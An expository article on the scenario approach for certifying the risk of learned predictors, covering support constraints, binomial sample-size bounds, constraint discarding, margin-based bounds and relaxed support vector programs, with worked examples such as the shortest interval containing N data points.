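# The scenario approach to certifying the risk of learned predictors

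## What a risk certificate says and what the method needs

The scenario approach fits a model to data and uses the same data to bound how often the model will fail on new cases. Marco Campi of the University of Brescia and Simone Garatti of the Politecnico di Milano developed much of the theory, which grew out of work that Campi did with Giuseppe Calafiore of the Politecnico di Torino in the early 2000s. The approach began in control engineering and has since spread to regression, classification and other kinds of learning. Models are usually tested on data held back from fitting. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) say the approach is distinctive because it needs no separate test set. Every data point helps both to fit the model and to certify it, which is useful when data are scarce.

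### Risk and empirical risk

Suppose someone has N measurements of a quantity and wants an interval that will also contain the next one. The natural choice is the shortest interval that contains all N. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) use this problem in *Scen-Opt* to introduce their open-source toolbox for the scenario approach. The problem is small enough to show every part of the method.

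Each measurement δ_i is a data point, also called a "scenario", which gives the method its name. The N data points are drawn independently from one distribution, which can be unknown. The predictor is the interval, and its parameters are its centre m and half-width h, so θ = (m, h). It fails on a number δ when δ lies outside the interval, so that |δ − m| > h. The appropriateness function f(θ, δ) = |δ − m| − h is positive exactly when the predictor fails.

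The risk of a predictor is the probability that it fails on a new data point:

Risk(θ) = P{δ : f(θ, δ) > 0}.

The same setup covers predictors with inputs and outputs. For example, a data point can be a pair (u, y), and the predictor can be a band of half-width h around the line a·u + b. Then θ = (a, b, h), and the predictor fails on (u, y) when |y − a·u − b| > h. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, certify such bands, which come from support vector regression.

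Nobody can compute the risk directly because P is unknown. We can instead compute the empirical risk, the fraction of training points on which the predictor fails. The shortest interval contains every training point by construction, so its empirical risk is always zero, but its true risk is larger. A new number falls outside the interval exactly when it is the smallest or the largest of the N + 1 numbers. All N + 1 come from the same distribution, so (ties aside) each is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest, and the new one is one of the two with probability 2/(N + 1). With N = 100, the interval misses the next number about 2% of the time on average.

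The same thing happens with any model fitted by optimisation. Fitting shrinks the interval until it touches the outermost data, and the fit takes no account of the region just beyond the edge, where new numbers can still fall. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, make the general point that optimisation drives the solution up against the constraints, which biases its true risk upwards relative to the share of training points whose constraints it violates.

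### Two probabilities

The 2% is an average over all the training sets that might have turned up. Once the interval is fixed, its risk is one definite number, and that number depends on the draw. A hundred measurements that happen to bunch together produce an interval that is too short, and the person holding them has no sign that anything is wrong. No useful bound on the risk can therefore hold for every possible training set. What the theory offers is a bound that holds for nearly all of them:

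Probability, over training sets, that Risk(θ*) ≤ ε is at least 1 − β.

Here θ* is the fitted predictor. The level ε bounds its risk on the next data point. The confidence parameter β is the largest allowed probability of drawing a training set for which this bound is false. A certificate is a bound on the risk together with its β.

Kostas Margellos's Oxford lectures, *C20 Robust Optimization* (Margellos, 2024), distinguish risk from confidence with the example of a doctor who tries a medicine on a group of patients. The doctor wants a new patient's chance of not being cured to be at most ε. Because the trial result depends on who happened to enrol, the doctor also wants a high probability, over possible groups of trial patients, that this bound holds. Results vary between samples in the same way when you toss a fair coin 100 times, record the share of heads, and repeat the experiment 50 times,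 getting values such as 0.55, 0.47 and 0.53.

For the interval, an exact formula links ε and β. Replace each number by the fraction of the distribution that lies below it. If the distribution is continuous, these fractions are uniform on [0, 1] whatever its shape, and their order is the order of the original numbers. The interval's risk is then one minus the distance r between the smallest and the largest fraction. For N uniform numbers, r has density N(N − 1)r^(N−2)(1 − r), and integrating from 0 to 1 − ε gives the probability that the risk exceeds ε:

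(1 − ε)^(N−1) · [1 + (N − 1)ε].

The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution, which is what "distribution-free" means. It appears in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008), but the underlying fact is much older. R Documentation's *tolIntNpar* credits Wilks (1941) with showing that the share of a continuous distribution covered by such an interval follows a beta distribution.

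With N = 100, the formula gives a 40% chance that the interval's risk exceeds 2%, a 3.7% chance that it exceeds 5%, and about a one in 3,100 chance that it exceeds 10%. Lowering β to one in a million, the usual order of magnitude in this literature, requires raising ε to about 15.4%.

Wooding and colleagues ran this case in Scen-Opt. From 100 points in [0, 1], the toolbox found an interval with centre 0.501 and half-width 0.498, and with β = 10⁻⁶ it certified a risk of at most 20.9%. If the points were drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the true risk of that interval would be about 0.4%. The certificate is therefore a very loose estimate of the risk, and most of the looseness comes from allowing it to be wrong for only one in a million samples of 100 points. The bound would be 15.4% if it used the fact that two points always determine the interval, but Scen-Opt applies a general formula that does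 not use it.

An upper bound on risk is easy to misread as an estimate. In another of their examples, a schedule for power plants, Wooding and colleagues obtained lower and upper risk bounds of 7.9% and 45.0% and described the result as a likelihood of about 55% of being correct on unseen data. But 55% is the minimum under these bounds, and the likelihood could be as high as 92%.

### The scenario program and its support constraints

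Finding the shortest interval is an optimisation problem, and the scenario approach works on problems of its form. A constraint is a condition that θ must meet, and here each data point contributes one. The values of θ that meet all of them form the feasible set. Among these, the user wants the one with the lowest cost c(θ), which for the interval is the half-width h. The result is the scenario program:

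minimise c(θ) subject to f(θ, δ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Each interval is a point in the plane with m on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis. The constraint from data point δ_i is h ≥ |δ_i − m|, which is the region on or above a V with its tip on the horizontal axis at δ_i. The feasible set is the region on or above all N Vs. Its lowest point is where the right arm of the leftmost V crosses the left arm of the rightmost V, at the m halfway between the smallest and largest data points. The other Vs lie below the boundary of the feasible set and do not affect it.

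The region above a V is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, and an intersection of convex sets is also convex. A function is convex when the segment joining any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Convex optimisation means minimising a convex function over a convex set. In such a problem, a solution that is the best among those near it is also the best overall. The interval is the easiest case, a linear program, because the condition |δ_i − m| ≤ h amounts to two linear inequalities.

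The shortest interval containing the numbers 3, 5, 8, 9 and 14 is [3, 14], with centre 8.5 and half-width 5.5. Deleting 5, 8 and 9, separately or together, leaves the interval unchanged, but deleting 14 shrinks it to [3, 9] and deleting 3 shrinks it to [5, 14]. A data point whose removal changes the solution is called a support constraint, so this interval has two, the smallest number and the largest. Campi and Garatti recall in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* that a convex scenario program has at most as many support constraints as θ has components. The interval reaches this limit because it has two components, its centre and half-width. The smallest upright rectangle around a cloud of points in the plane also reaches the limit, since it takes four numbers to describe and, barring coincidences, touches four of the points.

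Counting support constraints gives a bound on the risk for unseen data. A new data point makes the interval fail exactly when adding it to the training set would change the solution, that is, when it would become a support constraint of the enlarged problem. Among N + 1 data points, at most d can be support constraints, where d is the number of components of θ. The points are exchangeable, so the new one is a support constraint with probability at most d/(N + 1). Calafiore and Campi (2004) proved this bound on the average risk for every convex scenario program and every distribution in *Uncertain convex programs*. The interval's 2/(N + 1) is the case d = 2.

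Two predictors with the same empirical risk can differ widely in true risk. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2016) drew 1,000 points from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions and fitted the smallest ball that contained them all. The ball's empirical risk was zero, but its true risk was 3.67%, which they could calculate because they had generated the data. The smallest interval containing 1,000 numbers also has zero empirical risk, but it misses the next number only about 0.2% of the time. The ball's true risk is higher because its shape is determined by 28 of the points, whereas the interval is determined by two.

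The ball example also shows a limit on what β covers. When Campi and Garatti repeated the experiment 500 times, the number of support constraints ranged from 20 to 43. A certificate based on the observed count is correct for at least a fraction 1 − β of all training sets, whatever their counts. The same success rate is not guaranteed among only the training sets that gave a count of 28. Garatti and Campi proved in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that guarantees conditional on the count are impossible from the data alone, but mild prior information about the count's distribution makes them possible.

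### What the user must supply

The theory requires a cost, an appropriateness function and N independent draws from one distribution, but no model of that distribution. As Calafiore and Campi point out, the risk is measured under the same distribution that generates the data. A certificate obtained on one population therefore applies to new data from that population.

The requirement of independent draws is easy to break without noticing. One worked case in the Scen-Opt paper is a plan for radiation treatment of the prostate, where each data point is a possible displacement of the catheters. Wooding and colleagues used 200 displacements and concluded that the dose limits would hold for a new random placement with probability at least 85.9%. But only 75 of the displacements were random draws. The other 125 came from a regular grid, so they were not independent samples. The theorem would apply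 with N = 75 if the grid points were treated as fixed constraints, but the bound on the risk would then be weaker.

### A short history

In 1959 Charnes and Cooper introduced constraints that have to hold only with a given probability, which are extremely hard to handle exactly. Calafiore and Campi's paper, in print in 2005, replaced them with a random sample of ordinary constraints and bounded the risk of the result. In 2006 they gave a bound under which β falls exponentially as N grows. Campi and Garatti's binomial formula of 2008 is exact for a class of problems and cannot be improved for convex programs in general. Bounds computed after the solution, from the support constraints found, appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the idea to non-convex problems. Garatti and Campi's *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* gave two-sided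 bounds in 2019, and the software library pyuncertainnumber implements its formula. Between 2019 and 2021 Garatti and Campi applied these bounds to support vector methods. A 2023 theory of compression bounds the probability that a new observation changes a compressed version of the data. In 2025 Campi, Carè and colleagues extended the certificates to adversarial risk, the risk when someone may alter the data at deployment.

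### The order of work

Someone who has to produce a certificate proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Write down what counts as failure, as a function f(θ, δ), and what makes one predictor preferable to another, as a cost c(θ).
2. Choose β. If the data are still to be collected, choose the largest tolerable risk ε as well, and work out the N that the two require.
3. Collect the data and solve the scenario program. Where a few odd points would spoil the predictor, solve the relaxed version, in which a constraint may be broken at a price.
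4. Count the data points that determine the solution and convert the count into bounds on the risk. With the relaxed version, Campi and Garatti's advice in their 2020 paper is to solve for several prices, plot cost against certified risk, and pick a compromise from the plot.
5. Check the assumptions, above all that the data are independent draws from the distribution the predictor will meet.
6. If an adversary may alter the inputs, or the data at deployment will come from somewhere else, replace the plain certificate with one that allows for it.

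## Choosing the sample size before training

Someone who can still collect data needs to know how much is enough. The average bound d/(N + 1) cannot settle this, because a certificate has to hold for nearly all training sets. Campi and Garatti supplied a bound of that kind in 2008 for every convex scenario program with d decision variables, meaning that θ has d components:

P{Risk(θ*) > ε} ≤ sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i).

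Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of N. The sum on the right equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. To choose a sample size, the user raises N until the sum drops to β or below.

The sum depends only on N, d and ε, not on the cost function or the distribution of the data. The relation is an equality when, for every sample size of at least d, the program has exactly d support constraints with probability one. Campi and Garatti call such problems fully supported, and finding the shortest interval is one of them. With d = 2 the sum is (1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1), which rearranges into the formula derived from order statistics for the interval.

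The theorem assumes that the feasible set has a nonempty interior for any finite set of constraints, and that the program has exactly one solution. Neither assumption is very restrictive in practice. If the program has several solutions, the user can choose the one with the smallest norm, and the bound still holds. If the program might have no solution, the sum bounds the probability that a solution exists and has a risk above ε.

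### Why a convex program has at most d support constraints

Margellos proves this with Helly's theorem, a result about finite collections of convex sets in d-dimensional space. If every d + 1 of the sets have a point in common, then all the sets have a point in common.

Suppose that a convex scenario program had d + 1 support constraints. Each data point defines a convex set of the values of θ that satisfy its constraint. Add to these the convex set S of all θ with a lower cost than the solution θ*, and pick any d + 1 sets from the enlarged collection.

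If S is not among the d + 1 sets picked, they all contain θ*. If S is among them, the other d sets are constraints, so at least one of the d + 1 support constraints is left out. Removing a support constraint changes the solution, and because solutions are unique, the new one must have a lower objective value. It therefore lies in S and satisfies all the constraints that were picked. So any d + 1 of the sets share a point, and by Helly's theorem the whole collection does too. That point would satisfy every constraint and have a lower objective value than θ*, which contradicts the optimality of θ*.

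The argument needs convexity at every step. Without it, a program in two variables can have any number of support constraints.

### Deriving the binomial sum

The derivation is short for fully supported problems. It starts by fitting the predictor to d data points. The predictor's risk depends on which points are drawn, so let F(v) be the probability that the risk is at most v. F is still unknown.

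Now take N points. Exactly one group of d points supports the solution. Consider one particular group, say the first d points. It supports the solution exactly when the predictor fitted to these d points alone also satisfies the other N − d constraints. If that predictor has risk v, each of the other points satisfies its constraint with probability 1 − v, and all of them do so with probability (1 − v)^(N−d). Averaging over v gives the integral of (1 − v)^(N−d) dF(v). This is the same for every group, there are C(N, d) groups, and exactly one of them supports the solution, so

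C(N, d) · ∫₀¹ (1 − v)^(N−d) dF(v) = 1 for every N ≥ d.

These equations determine every moment of 1 − v, that is, the average of each of its powers. Only one distribution on [0, 1] has these moments, and it gives F(v) = v^d. We can check this directly for the interval, where d = 2, because two points drawn uniformly from [0, 1] are at least 1 − v apart with probability v².

To find the probability that the risk exceeds ε with N points, integrate the same expression from ε upwards, with dF(v) = d · v^(d−1) dv. For d = 2 this is

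N(N − 1) · ∫_ε^1 v(1 − v)^(N−2) dv = Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1) + (1 − ε)^N.

The first term comes from one integration by parts and the second from the integral that remains. In general, each integration by parts produces one term of the binomial sum.

Other convex programs sometimes have fewer than d support constraints, and for them the sum is only an upper bound. Campi and Garatti prove the bound by growing a ball around the solution until the ball touches the boundaries of d constraints. The ball then behaves like the solution of a fully supported problem, and it fails on new data at least as often as its centre does. In degenerate cases the ball does not have d support constraints, so they shift each constraint by a small random amount and let the shifts shrink to zero.

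In 2006, Calafiore and Campi published the bound C(N, d) · (1 − ε)^(N−d). The derivation gives this bound if (1 − v)^(N−d) is replaced by its largest value for v above ε. This replacement loosens the bound so much that, for d = 10, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, it requires 8,675 data points, compared with 2,942 for the binomial sum.

### From ε and β to a number of data points

For a target risk of 5% and β = 0.0001, the required sample size depends on d. The simplest predictor is a one-sided threshold set at the largest training value. It has d = 1, so the sum reduces to (0.95)^N, which first drops below 0.0001 at N = 180. The interval has d = 2, and the condition 0.95^(N−1) · [1 + 0.05(N − 1)] ≤ 0.0001 first holds at N = 230.

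For larger d the user can solve for N numerically or use an explicit formula. Margellos shows that this many points are always enough:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (d − 1 + ln(1/β)).

The proof starts with the Chernoff bound, a standard exponential limit on binomial tails, which shows that the sum is at most exp(−(Nε − d + 1)²/(2Nε)) when Nε exceeds d. The sum is therefore at most β if (Nε − d + 1)²/(2Nε) ≥ ln(1/β). Expanding the square turns the left side into Nε/2 − (d − 1) + (d − 1)²/(2Nε). The last term is never negative, so dropping it gives a slightly stricter condition, and solving for N gives the formula.

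The formula is convenient but generous. At ε = 5% it compares with the exact requirement as follows.

| d | β | Smallest N from the binomial sum | N from the explicit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 180 | 369 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 230 | 409 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 360 | 737 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 421 | 777 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 581 | 821 |

N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so higher confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Making β ten thousand times smaller doubles the sample for the threshold, from 180 to 360, while making ε ten times smaller, from 5% to 0.5%, raises it from 180 to 1,838.

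If the data already exist, the user fixes N and β and solves for ε, or fixes N and ε and solves for β. Campi and Garatti solve for β in an example with 1,650 points in the plane. They fit the strip of smallest vertical width that contains all the points, which has d = 3 (slope, intercept and half-width). The sum shows that the strip misses at most 1% of new points, with β = 10⁻⁵. The smallest disk that contains the points also has three parameters and gets the same certificate. The figure is exact for the strip but conservative for the disk, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter can determine the disk alone. The 2006 bound gives β = 48.4 here, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

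### Dropping points to lower the cost

A scenario program satisfies every training point, so a few odd ones can make an interval or a strip much wider than it needs to be. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, worked out what it costs to throw some of them away. The user removes r of the N points by any rule, for instance by repeatedly deleting the point whose removal lowers the cost most, and then solves the program for the rest. The only requirement is that the final solution fails on all the removed points. Then

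P{Risk(θ*) > ε} ≤ C(r + d − 1, r) · sum over i from 0 to r + d − 1 of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i).

Removing r points makes the bound larger in two ways: the sum has r more terms, and a factor now multiplies it. Both changes come from the proof. If the r points are chosen in advance and the predictor is fitted to the other N − r, a predictor with risk v fails on all r points with probability v^r. Combining this with the known limit on the distribution of v bounds the chance that the predictor fails on all r points and also has a risk above ε. But the user looks at the data before choosing which points to remove and could choose any of the C(N, r) possible sets, so the proof adds up the bounds for all of them.

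Campi and Garatti tested the trade on 2,000 points in the plane. They fitted a cubic curve with a strip of constant width around it, which makes d = 5, and removed points greedily in steps of ten. With β = 10⁻¹⁰ for each row, some of their results were:

| Points removed | Strip width | Certified risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 3.90 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
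| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The first ten removals cut the width by 29% and raised the certified risk by 1.4 percentage points. The last ten, from 80 to 90, cut the width by only 4%. The user may compare all ten strips before choosing one, because the ten certificates all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁹, which is one minus the sum of their β values.

In the last row the strip fails on 4.5% of the training points, and the certified risk is about twice that. The gap closes slowly as N grows. An explicit formula puts the number of points the user may drop at

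r ≤ εN − d + 1 − √(2εN · ln((εN)^(d−1)/β)),

so the share r/N approaches ε. At N = 2,000 and ε = 10% this formula gives 63 points, whereas solving the bound numerically gives at least 90.

Discarding points helps most when N is large and the tolerable risk is not tiny. For a threshold on uniformly distributed data with a tolerance of 20%, using 15 points and removing none gives a 3.5% probability that the risk exceeds 20%. The average risk is only about 6%, so the threshold is higher than necessary. With 552 points and the 93 largest removed, the probability of exceeding 20% is the same, but the average risk is 17%.

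The 17% follows from a formula in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026). The average risk after r removals is at most (r + d)/(N + 1). For the threshold, the average risk equals this bound, which is 94/553. The argument extends the one for support constraints. If the predictor fails on a new point, then once that point is added to the data set, it must be one of the removed points or one of the points that determine the solution. This requires a removal rule under which deleting any other point leaves the solution unchanged. Computing the same threshold is the basic step of conformal prediction, a related method that sets error margins from a model's ranked errors on held-out data.

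For d = 1 the factor C(r + d − 1, r) is 1, and it grows quickly with d. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos eliminated it in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) by restricting how points are removed. The user solves the program, removes a batch of d points that includes all the active constraints (those whose boundary passes through the solution), solves again, and repeats. The bound is then the sum alone, and the final solution need not fail on every removed point. Campi and Garatti had already shown that no bound covering every convex problem and removal rule can be smaller than this sum.

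For the interval, a batch consists of the smallest and largest values. At ε = 5% and β = 0.0001, dropping one batch raises the required sample size from 230 to 312, compared with 338 under the general bound.

A predictor with several outputs can use a separate threshold for each, with a different number of removed points. Calafiore's rule combines the certificates by adding up their risk levels and their values of β. It holds however the outputs depend on one another, but it can require a large sample. Suppose that ten thresholds share a total risk of 5% and a total β of 10⁻⁵ equally, with no points removed. Each threshold then needs a risk below 0.5% at β = 10⁻⁶, which takes 2,757 data points. Treating the ten thresholds as one scenario program with d = 10 takes 581.

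### When d overstates the difficulty

The binomial sum counts every decision variable, even those that the data barely constrain. Campi and Garatti fitted a ball in 100 dimensions, so θ has 101 components, but only 28 points determined the solution. With β = 10⁻⁶, the 2008 bound certifies a risk of at most 15.17%, about four times the true risk. Counting the support constraints after training gives a much tighter bound, but that count is available only after collecting the data.

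The required N depends on the largest number of support constraints that can occur, known as Helly's dimension, and d is only an upper limit on it. Grammatico (2016) derived smaller limits for problems with certain structures, which lower the required N. For example, if a model has fifty parameters but the data constrain only three of them, at most three data points can support the solution, so the user can put 3 in the formula in place of 50.

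When d is larger than N, the bound guarantees nothing, because the sum covers every possible number of heads and equals 1. This is always the case for kernel methods with common kernels such as the Gaussian. They search among functions that no finite list of parameters can describe, so d is infinite and no sample is large enough.

### Margins in place of dimension

*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) replaces d with a measure of how far the predictor is from violating its constraints. Each training point must satisfy f(θ, δ_i) ≤ −γ rather than f(θ, δ_i) ≤ 0, where the margin γ is a positive number that the user fixes beforehand.

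Lauer illustrates the effect with a disk of radius 1. Each data point is a random line that touches the disk, and θ is a point in the plane that must lie on the disk's side of the line. One θ lay on the correct side of all five sampled lines but outside the disk, and it failed on 20% of new lines. Every θ that cleared the same five lines by the margin lay inside the disk and had zero risk.

The theory covers constraints of the form f(θ, δ) = ψ(δ)·φ(θ) + η(δ), where ψ(δ) is a vector computed from the data point and φ(θ) a vector computed from the predictor. Polynomials in θ with uncertain coefficients have this form, and Lauer also covers combinations of such constraints. Let τ be the greatest possible length of ψ(δ) and Λ the greatest possible length of φ(θ). If

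N ≥ [2τΛ/γ + √(½ ln(1/β))]² / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − β every θ that clears all the training constraints by γ has a risk of at most ε. The proof rests on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions f(θ, ·) can match random plus and minus signs on N data points. For constraints of this form it is at most τΛ/√N whatever the dimension, and the result also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces.

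The guarantee applies to every θ with the required margin, so the user need not find the optimum, the problem need not be convex, and some components of θ may be integers. However, N grows with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for the binomial bound. The user must also know τ in advance, which is an assumption about the data that the binomial bound does not need. A larger margin shrinks the set of acceptable predictors, which can worsen the objective value.

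For τΛ/γ = 2, ε = 3% and β = 0.001, the margin formula requires about 38,000 data points. With the same ε and β, the binomial sum requires 304 for the interval, so margins are a poor choice for small problems. Lauer calculates that the margin formula is better for convex problems with d ≥ 573, but that comparison uses the explicit formula for N, which overestimates the data needed. Solving the binomial sum moves the crossover to roughly d = 1,040. Lauer also derives a bound that shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, but its constants are so large that the improvement shows mostly beyond 100,000 data points.

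### Solve, test, repeat

When fresh data are easy to get but the program takes a lot of computation to solve, the user can solve it with fewer points than the binomial bound requires, test the solution on fresh points, and start again with a new sample if the solution fails. Calafiore (2016), in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization*, calls this repetitive scenario design.

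For the interval, with ε = 5% and β = 0.0001 as before, suppose the user allows at most ten rounds. In each round, the user fits the interval to 60 points, tests it on 2,000 fresh ones, and accepts it if it misses at most 60 of the test points. An interval with a risk above 5% passes a single test with probability below 10⁻⁵, so the chance of accepting such an interval in ten rounds stays below 10⁻⁴. An interval fitted to 60 points passes a little over half the time. On average, the user therefore solves about two programs with 60 constraints each instead of one with 230, and uses nearly 4,000 test points.

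This trade makes sense when solving time rises steeply with N, as it can for non-convex programs, and a simulator supplies the test points. It isn't worthwhile for an interval, which takes almost no time to compute, and it doesn't help someone with a small, fixed data set.

Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, studied a user who faces a similar program again and again, such as a robot that replans its path as obstacles move. Each round adds information about how the risk depends on N. In a problem with exactly d support constraints, the risk follows a beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1, which is the distribution derived above. Berger and Jungers treat d as an unknown number k and estimate it as they go:

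1. Solve the program with the current N.
2. Compute the risk of the solution, or estimate it on fresh samples.
3. Find the k that makes all the risks recorded so far most likely.
4. Take the smallest N for which the fitted distribution puts the risk below ε with probability at least 1 − β, and return to step 1.

The user never has to count support constraints. If the problem always has the same number of them, the estimate provably converges to that number with probability one, and N eventually stays within one of the best possible value.

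Berger and Jungers tested the method at ε = 10% and β = 0.1. On a threshold and on a linear program with 20 variables, the estimates settled at 1 and 20, respectively. The method also met its target on path planning with 200 decision variables, a non-convex problem whose number of support constraints varies. When the obstacles drifted over time, it met the target after Berger and Jungers gave recent rounds more weight. On a 400-variable problem, the risk stayed below 10% in at least 90% of rounds with one data distribution but not with another. They attribute the failure to a number of support constraints that varies too much for any single k to describe.

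The fitted distribution is an estimate, so outside the fixed-number case the chosen N has no guarantee. Measuring the risk also takes many samples. On the 400-variable problems, Berger and Jungers used 10,000 fresh points per round, enough to estimate the risk to within 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the tolerance.

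## Counting support constraints after training and reading off the risk

Once the solver has finished, the user can count the actual support constraints instead of assuming the largest possible number. Campi and Garatti did this in 2016 for the ball in 100 dimensions. They counted 28 support constraints, which lowered the ball's certified risk at β = 10⁻⁶ from 15.17% to 6.71%.

Putting the observed count of 28 in place of d in the binomial sum gives 5.97%, which is not a valid certificate. With d = 28, the sum bounds the risk for programs that never have more than 28 support constraints, but a fresh sample for the ball can easily produce 35. Campi and Garatti show that a bound built by this substitution is false in general. The correct figure is only slightly higher, though, and no bound valid for every problem with 101 variables can go below 5.97%.

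The 2016 result gives only an upper bound and requires the predictor to satisfy every training point. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, added a lower bound and let the predictor fail on some training points.

### A price for breaking a constraint

Discarding odd points keeps them from widening the predictor, but it means solving the program again and again. The relaxed scenario program keeps all the points and charges for each violation:

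minimise c(θ) + ρ · (ξ_1 + … + ξ_N) subject to f(θ, δ_i) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The new variable ξ_i is the amount by which the predictor violates constraint i. It is zero when the predictor satisfies the constraint and f(θ, δ_i) otherwise. The penalty weight ρ is the amount that each unit of violation adds to the objective. A very large ρ recovers the original program, while a smaller ρ lowers c(θ) but allows more or larger violations. If c and f are convex in θ, the relaxed program is convex too.

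For the earlier numbers 3, 5, 8, 9 and 14, with ρ = 0.4, the full interval [3, 14] has half-width 5.5 and no violations, so its objective value is 5.5. The optimal interval is [5, 9], which has half-width 2 and misses 3 by 2 and 14 by 5, so its objective value is 2 + 0.4 · 7 = 4.8. Moving the right end outwards by a small amount a increases the half-width by a/2 and reduces the penalty for 14 by only 0.4a. Moving it inwards by a reduces the half-width by a/2 but increases the penalties for 9 and 14 by 0.8a in total. The same reasoning holds at the left end. With ρ above 0.5, moving either end outwards lowers the objective, and the solution is [3, 14] again.

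In Garatti and Campi's production planning example, a manufacturer has 2,000 records of how much of two resources each of 50 workplaces uses, and wants to produce as much as possible without running out. The plan that would have worked in all 2,000 cases depends on four of them, and its certified probability of running out is between 0 and 1.4% at β = 10⁻⁶. A relaxed plan with a count of 46 produces 50% more, and its certified probability of running out is between 0.9% and 4.7%.

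### Support vector regression

Support vector regression fits a band around a line or curve and predicts that new outputs will fall inside it. Campi and Garatti used the version with adjustable size, in which the optimisation also chooses how wide the band is. Each data point is a pair δ_i = (u_i, y_i) of an input and an output, and the relaxed program is

minimise γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ · (ξ_1 + … + ξ_N) subject to |y_i − ⟨w, u_i⟩ − b| − γ ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

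The centre line of the band is ⟨w, u⟩ + b, where ⟨w, u⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components. The band extends γ above and below this line, so γ plays the role that h played for the interval. (Lauer's margin is usually also written γ, but it is a different quantity.) The parameters are θ = (w, b, γ). The fixed number τ > 0 penalises large coefficients in w, which keeps the centre line from tilting to follow individual points.

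The weight ρ controls how many training points the band may miss. If the optimal band has γ > 0, widening it by a small amount a on each side raises the term γ by a and lowers the penalty by ρa for each point outside the band. Widening cannot improve on the optimum, so at most 1/ρ points lie outside. Narrowing the band by the same amount lowers γ by a and raises the penalty by ρa for each point on its edge or outside, so at least 1/ρ points lie there. With ρ = 0.01, for example, the band misses at most 100 training points, whatever the size of the training set.

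A straight centre line is often a poor fit, and a kernel turns it into a curve. The idea is to replace each raw input m with a long list of features computed from it, such as powers and products of its components, and to fit a straight line in terms of those features. The list may even be infinite. The computation never needs the list itself, because the program uses inputs only through inner products between them. The user supplies a function K(m, m′), the kernel, which returns the inner product of the two feature lists directly. The Gaussian kernel exp(−|m − m′|²) is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, so it acts as a measure of similarity. The centre line then has the form

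α_1 K(m_1, m) + … + α_N K(m_N, m) + b,

a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training input.

Even when the feature list is infinite, the solver has to find only N weights, one per training input. Any w is the sum of a combination of the training inputs' feature vectors and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part doesn't affect any constraint but adds to ‖w‖², so it is zero at the optimum. The binomial sum is still useless for kernels with infinitely many features, but the number of training points whose removal would change the band is at most N.

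### What to count

The complexity k of a relaxed solution is the number of training points with f(θ*, δ_i) ≥ 0. For the band, these are the points outside it or on its edge. For the interval [5, 9] above, k is 4 because 3 and 14 lie outside and 5 and 9 are the endpoints. When no point is outside, k is the number of support constraints of the original program.

Counting only the points outside would understate the risk. The argument behind the average bound d/(N + 1) also works for the relaxed program and shows by how much: the predictor fails on a new point exactly when that point would count towards k once it joined the training set. All N + 1 points are equally likely to be the new one, hence

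average risk with N points = (average of k with N + 1 points) / (N + 1).

Points on the boundary count as much toward this average as points outside. With 100 numbers and ρ = 0.4, the interval runs from the second smallest to the second largest. It misses 2% of its training points but misses the next number with probability 4/101, or about 4%.

The argument requires non-accumulation, the condition that a new data point has probability zero of falling exactly on the boundary of a fixed predictor. The band satisfies this condition when the output y has a probability density for each input.

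The same count works for other support vector methods, though the definition of failure can differ. A support vector machine sorts points into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of ⟨w, u⟩ − b, and its constraint is 1 − y(⟨w, u⟩ − b) ≤ ξ. A point can violate this constraint and still be on the correct side of the dividing line. The certified risk therefore includes some correctly classified points, so its upper bound also holds for the probability of misclassification, but its lower bound may not.

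### From the count to two bounds

For given N and β, and for each k from 0 to N − 1, consider this equation in t:

C(N, k) t^(N−k) = (β/2N) · [sum over i from k to N − 1 of C(i, k) t^(i−k)] + (β/6N) · [sum over i from N + 1 to 4N of C(i, k) t^(i−k)].

It has exactly two solutions with t ≥ 0. Call them t₁ and t₂, with t₁ ≤ t₂. The risk-bounding functions are

ε_up(k) = 1 − t₁ and ε_low(k) = max{0, 1 − t₂}.

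In the extreme case k = N, ε_up is 1, and the lower bound comes from the single solution that the equation then has. The theorem for the relaxed program is that, with k the complexity of the solution θ*,

Probability, over training sets, that ε_low(k) ≤ Risk(θ*) ≤ ε_up(k) is at least 1 − β.

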